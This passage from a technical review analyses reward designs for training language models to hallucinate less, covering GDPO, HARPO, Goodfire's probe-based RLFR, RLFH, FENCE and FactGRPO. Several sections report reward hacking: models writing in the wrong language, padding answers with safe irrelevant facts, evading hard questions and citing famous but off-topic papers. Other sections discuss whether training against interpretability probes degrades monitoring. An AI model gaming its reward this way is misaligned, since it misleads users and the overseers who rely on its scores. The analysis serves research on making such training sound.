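FSPO therefore uses the sentence scores a second time. After computing an output's advantage in the usual way, it reverses the sign for contradicted sentences in above-average outputs, which makes them less likely, and for supported sentences in below-average outputs, which makes them more likely. This partly solves the problem that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Oddly, it can also reinforce supported sentences more strongly in a worse output. A supported sentence gets +1.4 in an output with an advantage of −1.4, but only +0.2 in an output with an advantage of +0.2.

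Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with evidence. Its accuracy at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones on HaluEval's questions rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Reinforcement learning in general can produce much of such a gain, so the ablation is more informative. In it, FSPO outperformed both the answer score alone and the plain sum throughout training, on HaluEval and on a mathematics test. Applying the factuality scores to individual sentences therefore helped more than just adding them to the total.

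### Normalizing each score separately

Normalizing each score before adding them corrects for unequal spreads. MO-GRPO does this, as does *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). GDPO computes a separate GRPO advantage from each score and uses their weighted sum as the output's advantage. It then normalizes again over the whole training batch, which keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds scores.

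In the translation experiment, MO-GRPO stopped most of the exploitation. When the target language was Chinese, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were in another language before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's. But GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO once Ichihara and colleagues fixed the faulty score by adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language. Wrong-language outputs then fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%.

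Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. For example, when two outputs are each given two scores of 0 or 1, and their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the totals are 0 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the second output is now better on both scores. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

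In their other example, Liu and colleagues wrongly say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on the first measure and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no training signal. GDPO computes nonzero advantages for each score, but the advantages for the two scores are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. With two equally weighted scores, GDPO can't separate outputs whose totals are all the same. It can with unequal weights, and often with three or more scores.

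A more serious difficulty appears if we apply separate normalization, with equal weights, to the three revisions from the first table:

| Output | Support | Relevance | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good correction | +0.46 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.37 |
| Evasive answer | +0.93 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.23 |
| Answer with an error | −1.39 | +0.83 | +0.71 | +0.15 |

The good correction now ranks last. Its fluency is 0.9 and the others' is 1.0, but dividing by fluency's small standard deviation (0.047) turns this trivial gap into the largest penalty possible in a group of three. Separate normalization effectively divides each score's weight by that score's standard deviation within each group, so the weight increases most for the score on which the outputs differ least. GDPO's later normalization over the batch doesn't change the order.

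*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator stabilizes a score that is nearly constant. This works when every output gets the same score, but a constant far below 0.047 would have almost no effect here. A pass mark works better. If any fluency above 0.8 counts as 1, the fluency column becomes zero and the totals are +1.04, −0.48 and −0.56, so only the good correction gains probability.

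Fixed scaling is another option. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each score's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This also avoided the exploitation, with slightly worse results than MO-GRPO. Fixed scaling can't magnify small differences in a group with nearly uniform scores, but the estimates have to suit the new data, and theirs varied between domains. They also warn against aiming for equal influence when some scores are less reliable than others, which is usually the case when one of them measures hallucination.

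The measured benefits of GDPO are modest. Liu and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on calling software tools, and its accuracy averaged over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on programming tasks in *CorrGRPO*, training models of four sizes with seven scores each. GDPO's average differed from GRPO's by −0.01, −0.19, +0.12 and +1.60 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Their own method gained between 0.8 and 4.2 points over GRPO. It keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor, which depends on the correlations between the scores instead of their spreads. The designer's weights therefore still determine how outputs rank within a group, and only the size of the update changes.

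Ye and colleagues at Apple come closest to combining hallucination, relevance and fluency. Their reward for captions combines precision, recall against a reference caption, and a judge's average rating of clarity, fluency and coherence. A claim counts toward precision only if it is correct and refers to something a person could point to in the image, which excludes true but useless commentary. The language rating drops to zero if the caption is much longer or shorter than the reference. With each score normalized separately, a 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three of their benchmarks, which cover correctness and completeness, usefulness for answering questions, and overall preference. Another model, trained mainly for usefulness, scored higher on the usefulness benchmark (82.6 against 75.0), but its captions were more than twice as long and its preference score fell below the untrained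 model's.

### When changing the weights is not enough

Liu and colleagues also tested whether giving a goal a smaller weight makes a model prioritize it less. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one score for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Length is much easier to control than correctness. The smaller model they tried first reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

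Counting the length score only for right answers worked better. This gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. With GRPO, the same gate raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%. The gate also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable.

Like length, fluency is easy for current models, while avoiding hallucination is hard. However, the mathematics gate had an advantage over a hallucination gate because it relied on comparison with a known answer instead of a fallible detector.

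### HARPO's gated reward

HARPO tests a gate on hallucination directly. Its reward combines HA-GRM's hallucination score (1 if it flags nothing, otherwise minus the flagged share of the text) with a writing score from its comparison with a reference answer:

reward = hallucination part + writing part, if HA-GRM flags nothing

reward = hallucination part, if it flags anything

Yu and colleagues combined this gate with a schedule for the training data. The prompts were 2,217 summarization tasks, 1,452 questions with source texts and 3,000 creative writing requests. The share of creative prompts at step t of T was

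share = 0.9 × cos(πt / 2T) + 0.05

so it fell from 95% at the start to 69% halfway through and 5% at the end. The idea was to begin with what the model already did well, then move to faithfulness while keeping a few creative prompts so that it would not forget how to write.

The table compares HARPO with three other ways of training Qwen3-4B. One used only the hallucination reward, another used only the writing reward, and the third, the linear mixture, averaged the two after rescaling the writing score to run from 0 to 1. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that HA-GRM judged hallucinated, first for summaries of 831 documents and then for answers to 2,556 questions. The last two give scores on the creative and general parts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses.

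| Training | Summaries hallucinated | Answers hallucinated | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Linear mixture | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

A composite is necessary because training on hallucination alone cut the creative writing score by over 40%, and training on writing alone more than tripled hallucination in summaries. HARPO avoided both outcomes. It had far fewer flagged summaries than the linear mixture (9 against 31) and more than twice the score on general prompts, but slightly worse results on the other two measures. HARPO also improved on the untrained model on all four measures for the other four Qwen models that Yu and colleagues tried, but they ran the linear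 mixture only on Qwen3-4B.

The gate may deserve only limited credit, because the linear mixture already ranks every unflagged response above every flagged one. Under the mixture, an unflagged response earns at least (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 however badly written it is, and a flagged one always earns less than 0.5. The gate widens this gap and stops rewarding good writing in flagged responses. This matters most when HA-GRM flags the whole group, because the mixture still favors the better-written responses, while the gate favors those with the smallest flagged share.

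The schedule had a large effect of its own:

| Data schedule | Summaries hallucinated | Answers hallucinated | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 4.09 | 1.17 | 23.65 |
| Faithful tasks first, creative last | 9.64 | 1.72 | 34.30 |
| Creative tasks first, faithful last (HARPO) | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 |

HARPO did worse than the linear mixture on all three measures when trained with a fixed mix, and it produced more hallucinated summaries than the untrained model when the schedule was reversed. What the model was trained on last seems to have influenced it most. Yu and colleagues say that the linear mixture used the same training data as HARPO, but not whether it followed the same schedule, and they describe the comparison as one between complete training configurations. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the gate's effect, which could be tested by training with both rewards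 on both schedules.

Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also point out that they measured the hallucination rates with HA-GRM, the same model that supplied the training reward. On the summaries in RAGTruth's test set, HA-GRM detected only 61% of the hallucinated responses. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the tables, and the gap may be largest for the models trained on HA-GRM's verdicts, because training can favor the errors HA-GRM misses.

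## Training a model to retract or correct its own claims

HARPO scores a whole response, so its reward gives the policy little information about which sentence was at fault. *Features as Rewards*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which instead rewards how a model handles a single doubtful claim. The team used RLFR to train Google's Gemma-3-12B. When a probe flags a claim in the model's answer, the model writes a short intervention that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. Other probes then estimate whether the intervention worked.

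### What a probe reads

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand activations, and a probe predicts some property of the text from these numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used the simplest kind to flag invented names, dates and citations. For each token it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

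where h is the token's activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check details in long answers by searching the web. They then adjusted w and b until p was high for unsupported details and low for supported ones. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B the finished probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

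*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that measures of a model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters. This conflicts with Obeso and colleagues' comparison, which used long answers like those in RLFR. *Detection Without Correction* also tried to correct errors by steering seven models' activations along the direction the probe had found, but the steering corrected none. This failure doesn't count against RLFR, which uses probes only to score text.

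The Goodfire team trained four probes, all larger than the one above. One marks where each claim starts and ends, one estimates whether the claim is a hallucination, and the other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels by checking about 5 million claims in 77,000 of Gemma's answers, and found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then wrote an intervention for each unsupported claim, maintaining 39% of these claims, correcting 48% and retracting 13%. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

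### From a flagged claim to a reward

In one of the team's examples, Gemma cites a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant called *Machine Learning*, which doesn't exist. During training, once a probe gives such a claim at least a 0.7 probability of being a hallucination, the policy writes 32 interventions for it. In outline, each one earns

reward = legibility × substance × probe's estimate that it worked

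A frozen copy of Gemma scores legibility and substance, each as 0 or 1. To count as substantive, a retraction has to name what it withdraws, and a correction also has to offer a specific replacement. Because the reward multiplies its terms, a vague apology earns nothing even if the probe scores it highly. Under the full rule, illegible or overlong text gets −0.2 instead of 0, the probe's estimate is kept between 0.1 and 0.95, and a correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65.

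As in GRPO, training compares the 32 interventions for the same claim with one another. The reward applies only to the intervention, so the policy can't gain by writing a worse draft, which was possible with some of the improvement bonuses described earlier.

However, the reward for maintaining a claim is always 0. Before training, Gemma maintained well over a third of the true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake. After training, it maintained almost none of them. It had learned to treat nearly every flag as correct, so the quality of the detection probe matters more.

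### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The policy writes the intervention, but the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the same text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire paper, explains that if a probe reads the policy's own activations, training can raise the score by making better text more likely, or by changing the activations so that the same text scores higher. Blocking the update from passing through the probe removes the direct incentive to change the activations, but they still shift as the policy trains. With a frozen copy, a given text always gets the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different.

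In experiments on harmful responses, Fel and colleagues found that a detector on a frozen copy of the model reduced harm more than probes they updated during training, at the same level of usefulness. It also left the trained model easier to monitor. *Drop the Act* (2026) also uses a frozen copy, to detect reasoning steps that a model writes only for show. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) freezes its classifier too, and subtracts the estimated risk of hallucination from a score for matching the right answer.

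Critics of this kind of training argue, for example in the forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, that optimizing against an interpretability tool eventually degrades it. The Goodfire team saw little sign of this. The detection probe caught 62% of the untrained model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's. When the team used the reward probes to choose among 32 interventions, about 55% of the choices succeeded, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy. But the training run lasted only 360 updates, and the team accepts that more training could change the result.

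The probes also selected interventions better than Gemma's own ratings did. Out of 256 interventions per hallucination, all written by the untrained model, those selected by the probes succeeded 34% of the time and those selected by Gemma's ratings succeeded 22% of the time. A single random intervention succeeded 17% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more. LLM-CAS relies on this kind of judge, a copy of the model it is correcting.

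### Holding corrections to retractions at 60 to 40

Retractions are easier to get right than corrections because a model can retract a claim without knowing the truth. The team scaled the reward for retractions by 0.65 to favor corrections, but this alone was not enough. If the probes' estimates matched the success rates in the training data, an average retraction would receive a reward of about 0.45 (0.65 × 0.69), and an average correction would receive 0.15. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to retract nearly everything.

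The team therefore set a target of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, and enforced it with an adjustable charge λ on retractions:

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe's estimate − λ)

The penalty on retractions starts at zero. If 90% of interventions are retractions, it rises by 0.1 per step. After five such steps, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.26 instead of 0.59, and a correction with a 30% chance of success becomes the better choice. On claims where Gemma cannot supply the correct fact, corrections score even lower, so retraction is still the better choice. The penalty controls the overall balance between retractions and corrections, and the comparison among the 32 interventions determines which claims the policy tries to correct.

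The table shows how the policy changed during training. It gives the percentage of caught hallucinations that each kind of intervention resolved, averaged over three runs, with one intervention per claim.

| Training steps | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| 96 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 30.8 |
| 180 | 12.4 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| 360 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 52.2 |

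By step 60 the policy had moved heavily toward retraction, presumably before the penalty had grown large enough to stop it. It already resolved as many errors as the final policy. The remaining 300 steps mostly replaced retractions with fixes, which is worthwhile only if a fix is more useful to the reader than a retraction.

The team also chose the 60% target, and Gemma may not know the truth that often. If six in ten interventions were still corrections at test time, only a little over a quarter of the corrections in the last row of the table fixed the error. A failed correction can leave the reader with a second false statement, which is arguably worse than a retraction.

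### Where the 58 percent comes from

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts, with the best of 32 interventions for each flagged claim. At test time the probes run alongside the trained model. When they flag a claim, the model inserts its intervention into the answer and continues writing from there. The team's published counts, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction comes from:

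| Stage | Hallucinations per response | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Interventions inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Net of errors resolved and true claims spoiled | 7.4 | 13 points |

The trained policy makes slightly fewer errors by itself, but the largest part of the reduction comes from inserting the interventions, because an early correction stops the model from building on the error and seems to make it more careful afterward. In the last step, the interventions resolve 3.1 errors per response but also wrongly change 0.9 true claims, which are counted as new errors.

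The probes catch 56% of the hallucinations that the model still makes in the final text. Of those caught, the model fixes 22%, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%, so it fixes or retracts about a third of the total. The false statement also stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", and the reader has to follow the revision.

Even a successful fix can be vague. In the Valiant example, the model replaced the invented book with the statement that his contributions appeared in research papers during the 1980s. Gemini graded this as fixed, although the model didn't name the 1984 paper it should have cited. In a mishandled example, the model invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and then retracted the case itself, writing that it didn't seem to exist.

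We can separate the effects of training and inserting the text by comparing models with and without each. When no text is inserted, the figures below still count the errors that the interventions would have resolved. All the figures use a single intervention per claim. The second row shows results for a model that the team fine-tuned on the labelled corrections and retractions without reinforcement learning, and evaluated in only one run.

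| Model | Interventions not inserted | Interventions inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 6% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 10% | 39% |
| RLFR | 31% | 57% |

In the table, untrained Gemma with inserted interventions does as well as the trained model without them. Training and inserting interventions each add about 25 points to the reduction, whether or not the other is used. A developer could get more than half of the full reduction by running the probes and inserting interventions, without reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 32 interventions adds only about one point to the final result.

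In about 3% of responses, a mistaken insertion near the start derailed the rest. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the model corrected one detail and later said it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### How well the result holds up

The policy reached its score while making nearly as many claims as untrained Gemma. Without inserted interventions, it made 63.4 checkable claims per response, compared with Gemma's 63.6. Inserting interventions lowered this to 59.1, but the share of claims that were hallucinated fell proportionally much more, from about 25% to 16%. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged.

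A bigger concern, as with HARPO, is that Gemini did the final grading and also shaped the reward by labelling the probes' training data. If Gemini tends to label certain true claims as false, the policy is rewarded for retracting them, and the final evaluation counts those retractions as successes. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand but did not give an error rate.

Obeso and colleagues give error rates for a similar checker. It agreed with a person on 84% of 50 details, caught 80.6% of the errors they had planted in text based on Wikipedia, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, about 8 of the 17.5 claims counted as hallucinations per response before training would be true. Goodfire's checker is probably more accurate, because it checks every claim twice and counts a hallucination only if both checks agree.

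The evidence that the model kept its other skills is also limited. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this drop is more than sampling noise. Scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less, but some of those tests may not have worked. The team measured Gemma before this training at 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, while Google reports 83.8. A test that misses most of the model's correct answers would also miss many changes in its ability.

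The probes make the reward much cheaper. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini instead would have required grading 32,768 interventions per step, which comes to $344,064 at $35 per thousand web searches, or about ninety times as much. But the $3,818 excludes the labels used to train the probes. Those took roughly a million requests to verify claims and another 660,000 to grade interventions, which would cost about $58,000 at the same price. With the labels included, the first run is between five and six times cheaper with probes than with Gemini. Later runs could reuse the probes and save more.

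### RLFH: attaching verdicts to tokens

Developers can also use verdicts on claims to train a model to write better first drafts. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called RLFH. The model being trained answers a question, splits its own answer into claims and compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. It then labels each claim as correct, wrong or too unclear to verify, with separate labels for hedged claims, and rates how informative the claim is from 1 to 5.

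RLFH then converts these labels into rewards at particular tokens. A program finds the words in the answer that correspond to each claim and places the claim's truth reward on the last of them. PPO can therefore penalize a false claim in the middle of an otherwise good answer. For a claim with truth value f and informativeness value g,

truth reward = f × |g|

informativeness reward for a sentence = 1.2 × log(1 + sum of its claims' g)

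with a floor that keeps the logarithm defined. In the settings for Llama-3.1-8B, f is 0.2 for a correct claim, −1.8 for an unverifiable one and −2.2 for a wrong one. A claim that directly answers the question has a g of 1.2.

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it makes a claim. Suppose a sentence contains one claim that answers the question, and its informativeness rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The sentence receives 0.95 for informativeness, plus 0.24 if the claim is right or minus 2.64 if it is wrong, totaling 1.19 or −1.69. If every claim is either right or wrong, including this one raises the expected reward only when the model has at least a 59% chance of being right. Because the logarithm flattens out, a second equally useful claim in the same sentence needs at least a 74% chance.

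Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They tested on other HotpotQA questions, SQuAD questions and biographies. Average factual precision rose from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama gained less when the reward was placed differently, reaching 0.647 with one combined reward for the whole response and 0.669 with rewards at the end of each sentence.

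Some of the gain came from the models answering less often. Qwen's response rate for biographies fell from 73% to 59%, and Llama's from 84% to 79%. But on HotpotQA, Llama answered every question and gave more correct facts than before (6.2 per response, up from 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones.

The judge in RLFH changes along with the policy, unlike RLFR's probes. Wen and colleagues warn that a model judging itself could learn to approve its own errors. The Wikipedia passages limit this risk, and a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the final answers. Llama averaged 0.686 with the current policy as the judge, compared with 0.663 to 0.679 with three fixed judges. For Qwen, the current policy tied with the best fixed judge.

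### FENCE: revising answers to make training pairs

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluator, FENCE, to write better training examples for the model. FENCE is a version of Llama3-8B trained on public datasets in which people had judged claims against documents. A larger Llama model added written explanations, and the researchers kept an explanation only when its verdict matched the human label. On a benchmark of human-labelled claims, FENCE's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for Llama3-8B before this training and 75.3% for GPT-4.

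To build the training data, the researchers first have the model being trained write several answers to each prompt. FENCE checks every claim in them against search results, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph. If a claim fails, the researchers ask the model, without giving it any documents, whether the claim is factual. If the model outputs "unknown", it removes the claim. Otherwise, it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation. It then continues writing from the revised passage, so later text doesn't build on the error.

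The removal step is included because earlier research suggests that training a model to state facts it has only weakly learned can make it hallucinate more. RLFR uses a target ratio to handle the choice between correcting and withdrawing claims, while FENCE queries the model about each claim.

FENCE then scores the original and revised answers by factual precision. The model trains first directly on the best answers, then on preference pairs with DPO. The table gives results for Llama3-8B on 100 test biographies, after training on 400 prompts. The second row is for a model trained on ranked answers that were not revised.

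| Training data | Supported claims | Errors | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96% |
| Ranked answers | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89% |
| Ranked answers, every error corrected | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37% |
| Ranked answers, errors corrected or removed | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41% |

Ranking alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Removing unfamiliar claims instead of correcting them adds only one point, which is small for a test of 100 biographies. However, the advantage also appeared with different numbers of top answers. More rounds of revision kept improving the accuracy of the training answers, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round. It also refused to answer more often when asked about obscure people. Even so, the average number of supported claims rose, so the higher precision did not come from shorter answers.

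FENCE cut errors in first drafts by 37%, while RLFR's policy alone made 10% fewer errors. The results are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different models, prompts and checkers. Still, a gap in this direction would be expected, because FENCE trained its model on complete answers, whereas RLFR rewarded only what the model wrote after a probe had flagged a claim. A developer who can't run probes alongside the finished model would therefore have more reason to train on revised drafts than on interventions.

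## How models exploit a reward that leaves something out

A reward made up of accurate scores can still mislead training if it leaves out something that matters. Adding a score for the missing quality usually helps, but the new score leaves things out too. The best-documented case is FactGRPO (ICML 2026), because Chen and colleagues at Meta trained models with different parts of the reward switched off.

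### What FactGRPO pays for

For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win

where win is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's own, and 0 otherwise. The three terms measure precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims, and it also lowers the reward most for very short answers. At perfect precision, one claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. A single true sentence scored higher than a biography with nine supported claims out of ten under plain precision, but here the biography scores higher, 0.82 to 0.50. The protection is weak, though, because three certain facts (0.75) still score higher than an answer with 28 supported claims out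 of 40 (0.68). The detail term reverses that order if λ is 0.1, giving 0.89 for the three facts and 1.02 for the longer answer.

The detail term also lets the policy gain reward, on average, by adding less certain claims. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported. Another claim raises the precision term, on average, only if it has more than a 73% chance of passing the check. For the two terms together, the threshold is 65% with λ at 0.1 and 72% with λ at 0.01. Neither term depends on what the claim is about, so a general fact that the model almost certainly knows adds more reward than a specific one that it has a 70% chance of getting right, even if the user asked for the specific one.

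The relevance term is meant to correct this. The team set μ at 0.1, so a win adds as much reward as ten points of precision, or about four more supported claims in an answer with 40. The team told the judge to ignore length and not to verify facts, so that the term doesn't measure truth a second time.

### What each term changed

The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's.

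| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
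| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

GRPO training on the precision term alone made answers more detailed, although precision rewards usually have the opposite effect. The average number of supported claims first fell from 23.5 to 17.5, when the team fine-tuned Llama on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt. GRPO then raised it to 30.0. The 1 in the denominator may have helped a little, but adding any claim that is more likely than average to be true also raises precision, so a policy can increase its reward by adding safe facts.

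The fall in the win rate to 43.5% suggests that some of those facts were irrelevant. With the detail term added, precision and detail both rose further while the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. However, the detail term is only 0.0024 higher for 38.3 supported claims than for 30.0. The ablation has one result per setting, so part of the difference could be variation between training runs.

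Adding relevance to precision raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Restoring the detail term at a weight of 0.01 produced 13% more supported claims, but lowered precision by one point and the win rate slightly. At a weight of 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds 0.07 to the reward, which nearly offsets losing the comparison.

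The team chose the version with precision and relevance as its main model, so the detail term had a weight of zero. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that the precision term still slightly favors longer answers. At 68% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 adds about 0.005 to the term.

Training with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The team had chosen the preference pairs for their difference in precision and kept the two answers in each pair similar in length, because DPO otherwise learned to write much shorter answers. Matching the lengths preserved detail but did not make the answers more relevant. GRPO without a relevance term also fell well short of the main model, so DPO accounts for only part of the 16.6-point gap in win rate.

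### When a win is worth too little

The answer about Leon Wildes that was mostly about immigration law made 21 claims, all true, so its precision term is 21/22, or 0.95. A direct attempt to describe his life might have six supported claims out of ten, which gives 0.55. Even if the direct answer wins its comparison and the evasive one loses, the evasive one scores higher, 0.95 to 0.65. A weight of 0.1 can prevent the policy from sacrificing relevance for a few points of precision, but not for forty. The incentive to evade is therefore strongest on subjects that the model knows little about.

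The results on individual benchmarks partly fit this. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts checked by people, the untrained model's precision was only 22.2%. Training raised it to 54.8% and increased the number of supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but the trained model's win rate was 47.1%, the only one below 50% among the six benchmarks. Biographies are a counterexample, because the untrained model's precision was nearly as low there (25.9%) but the trained model won 59.8% of comparisons.

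Padding can also be milder than the lecture on immigration law. In its answer about Bellevue Hospital, the trained model left out the invented founder and the claim about Quine, and added the hospital's address. It also wrote that the hospital has a broad range of specialties and that, like many others, it played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both statements are true of most large city hospitals, so they tell the reader almost nothing about Bellevue. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which failed to reproduce FactGRPO's gains in a much shorter training run, found many supported claims that didn't address the prompt.

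### Paying for more claims

A stricter truth score makes the loss of detail worse. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored an answer 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for garbled text and for giving no extra information.

That second penalty is too small to stop the model from leaving out detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, all five claims in a short answer are supported 77% of the time, and all 14 claims in a longer one 49% of the time. Even after the full penalty, the short answer's average reward is 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the longer one.

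After training, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B made 5.4 claims per answer to questions about a supplied document, down from 14.2, while the share of supported claims rose from 85.2% to 94.0%. The average answer lost about two unsupported claims and seven supported ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim does. Another model, Qwen3-4B, declined about 30% of the questions on a biography test after training, and the main accuracy measure counts an answer with no claims as correct.

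They then tried two other ways to encourage detail. One rewarded the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. The policy wrote more claims, but on all three long-answer benchmarks it had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. This ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, whereas FactGRPO's detail term counts only supported claims.

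The other was a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's. This bonus hardly changed the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers, although they wanted it to ignore accuracy.

### References that exist but miss the point

Relevance can also suffer when the truth score is close to perfect. In a student project at Stanford, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop inventing references in answers to medical questions. A program looked up each reference in two databases of scholarly publications. In a test on 47 references, it accepted no fabricated ones and rejected about 8% of the real ones. The reward was

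reward = (real − 2 × fabricated) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

or −1 for an answer with no references. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 test questions, with four answers to each. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the total per answer barely changed.

The model achieved this partly by citing famous work. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. Citing famous papers helps when they are relevant to the question, but they aren't always. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, whereas the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

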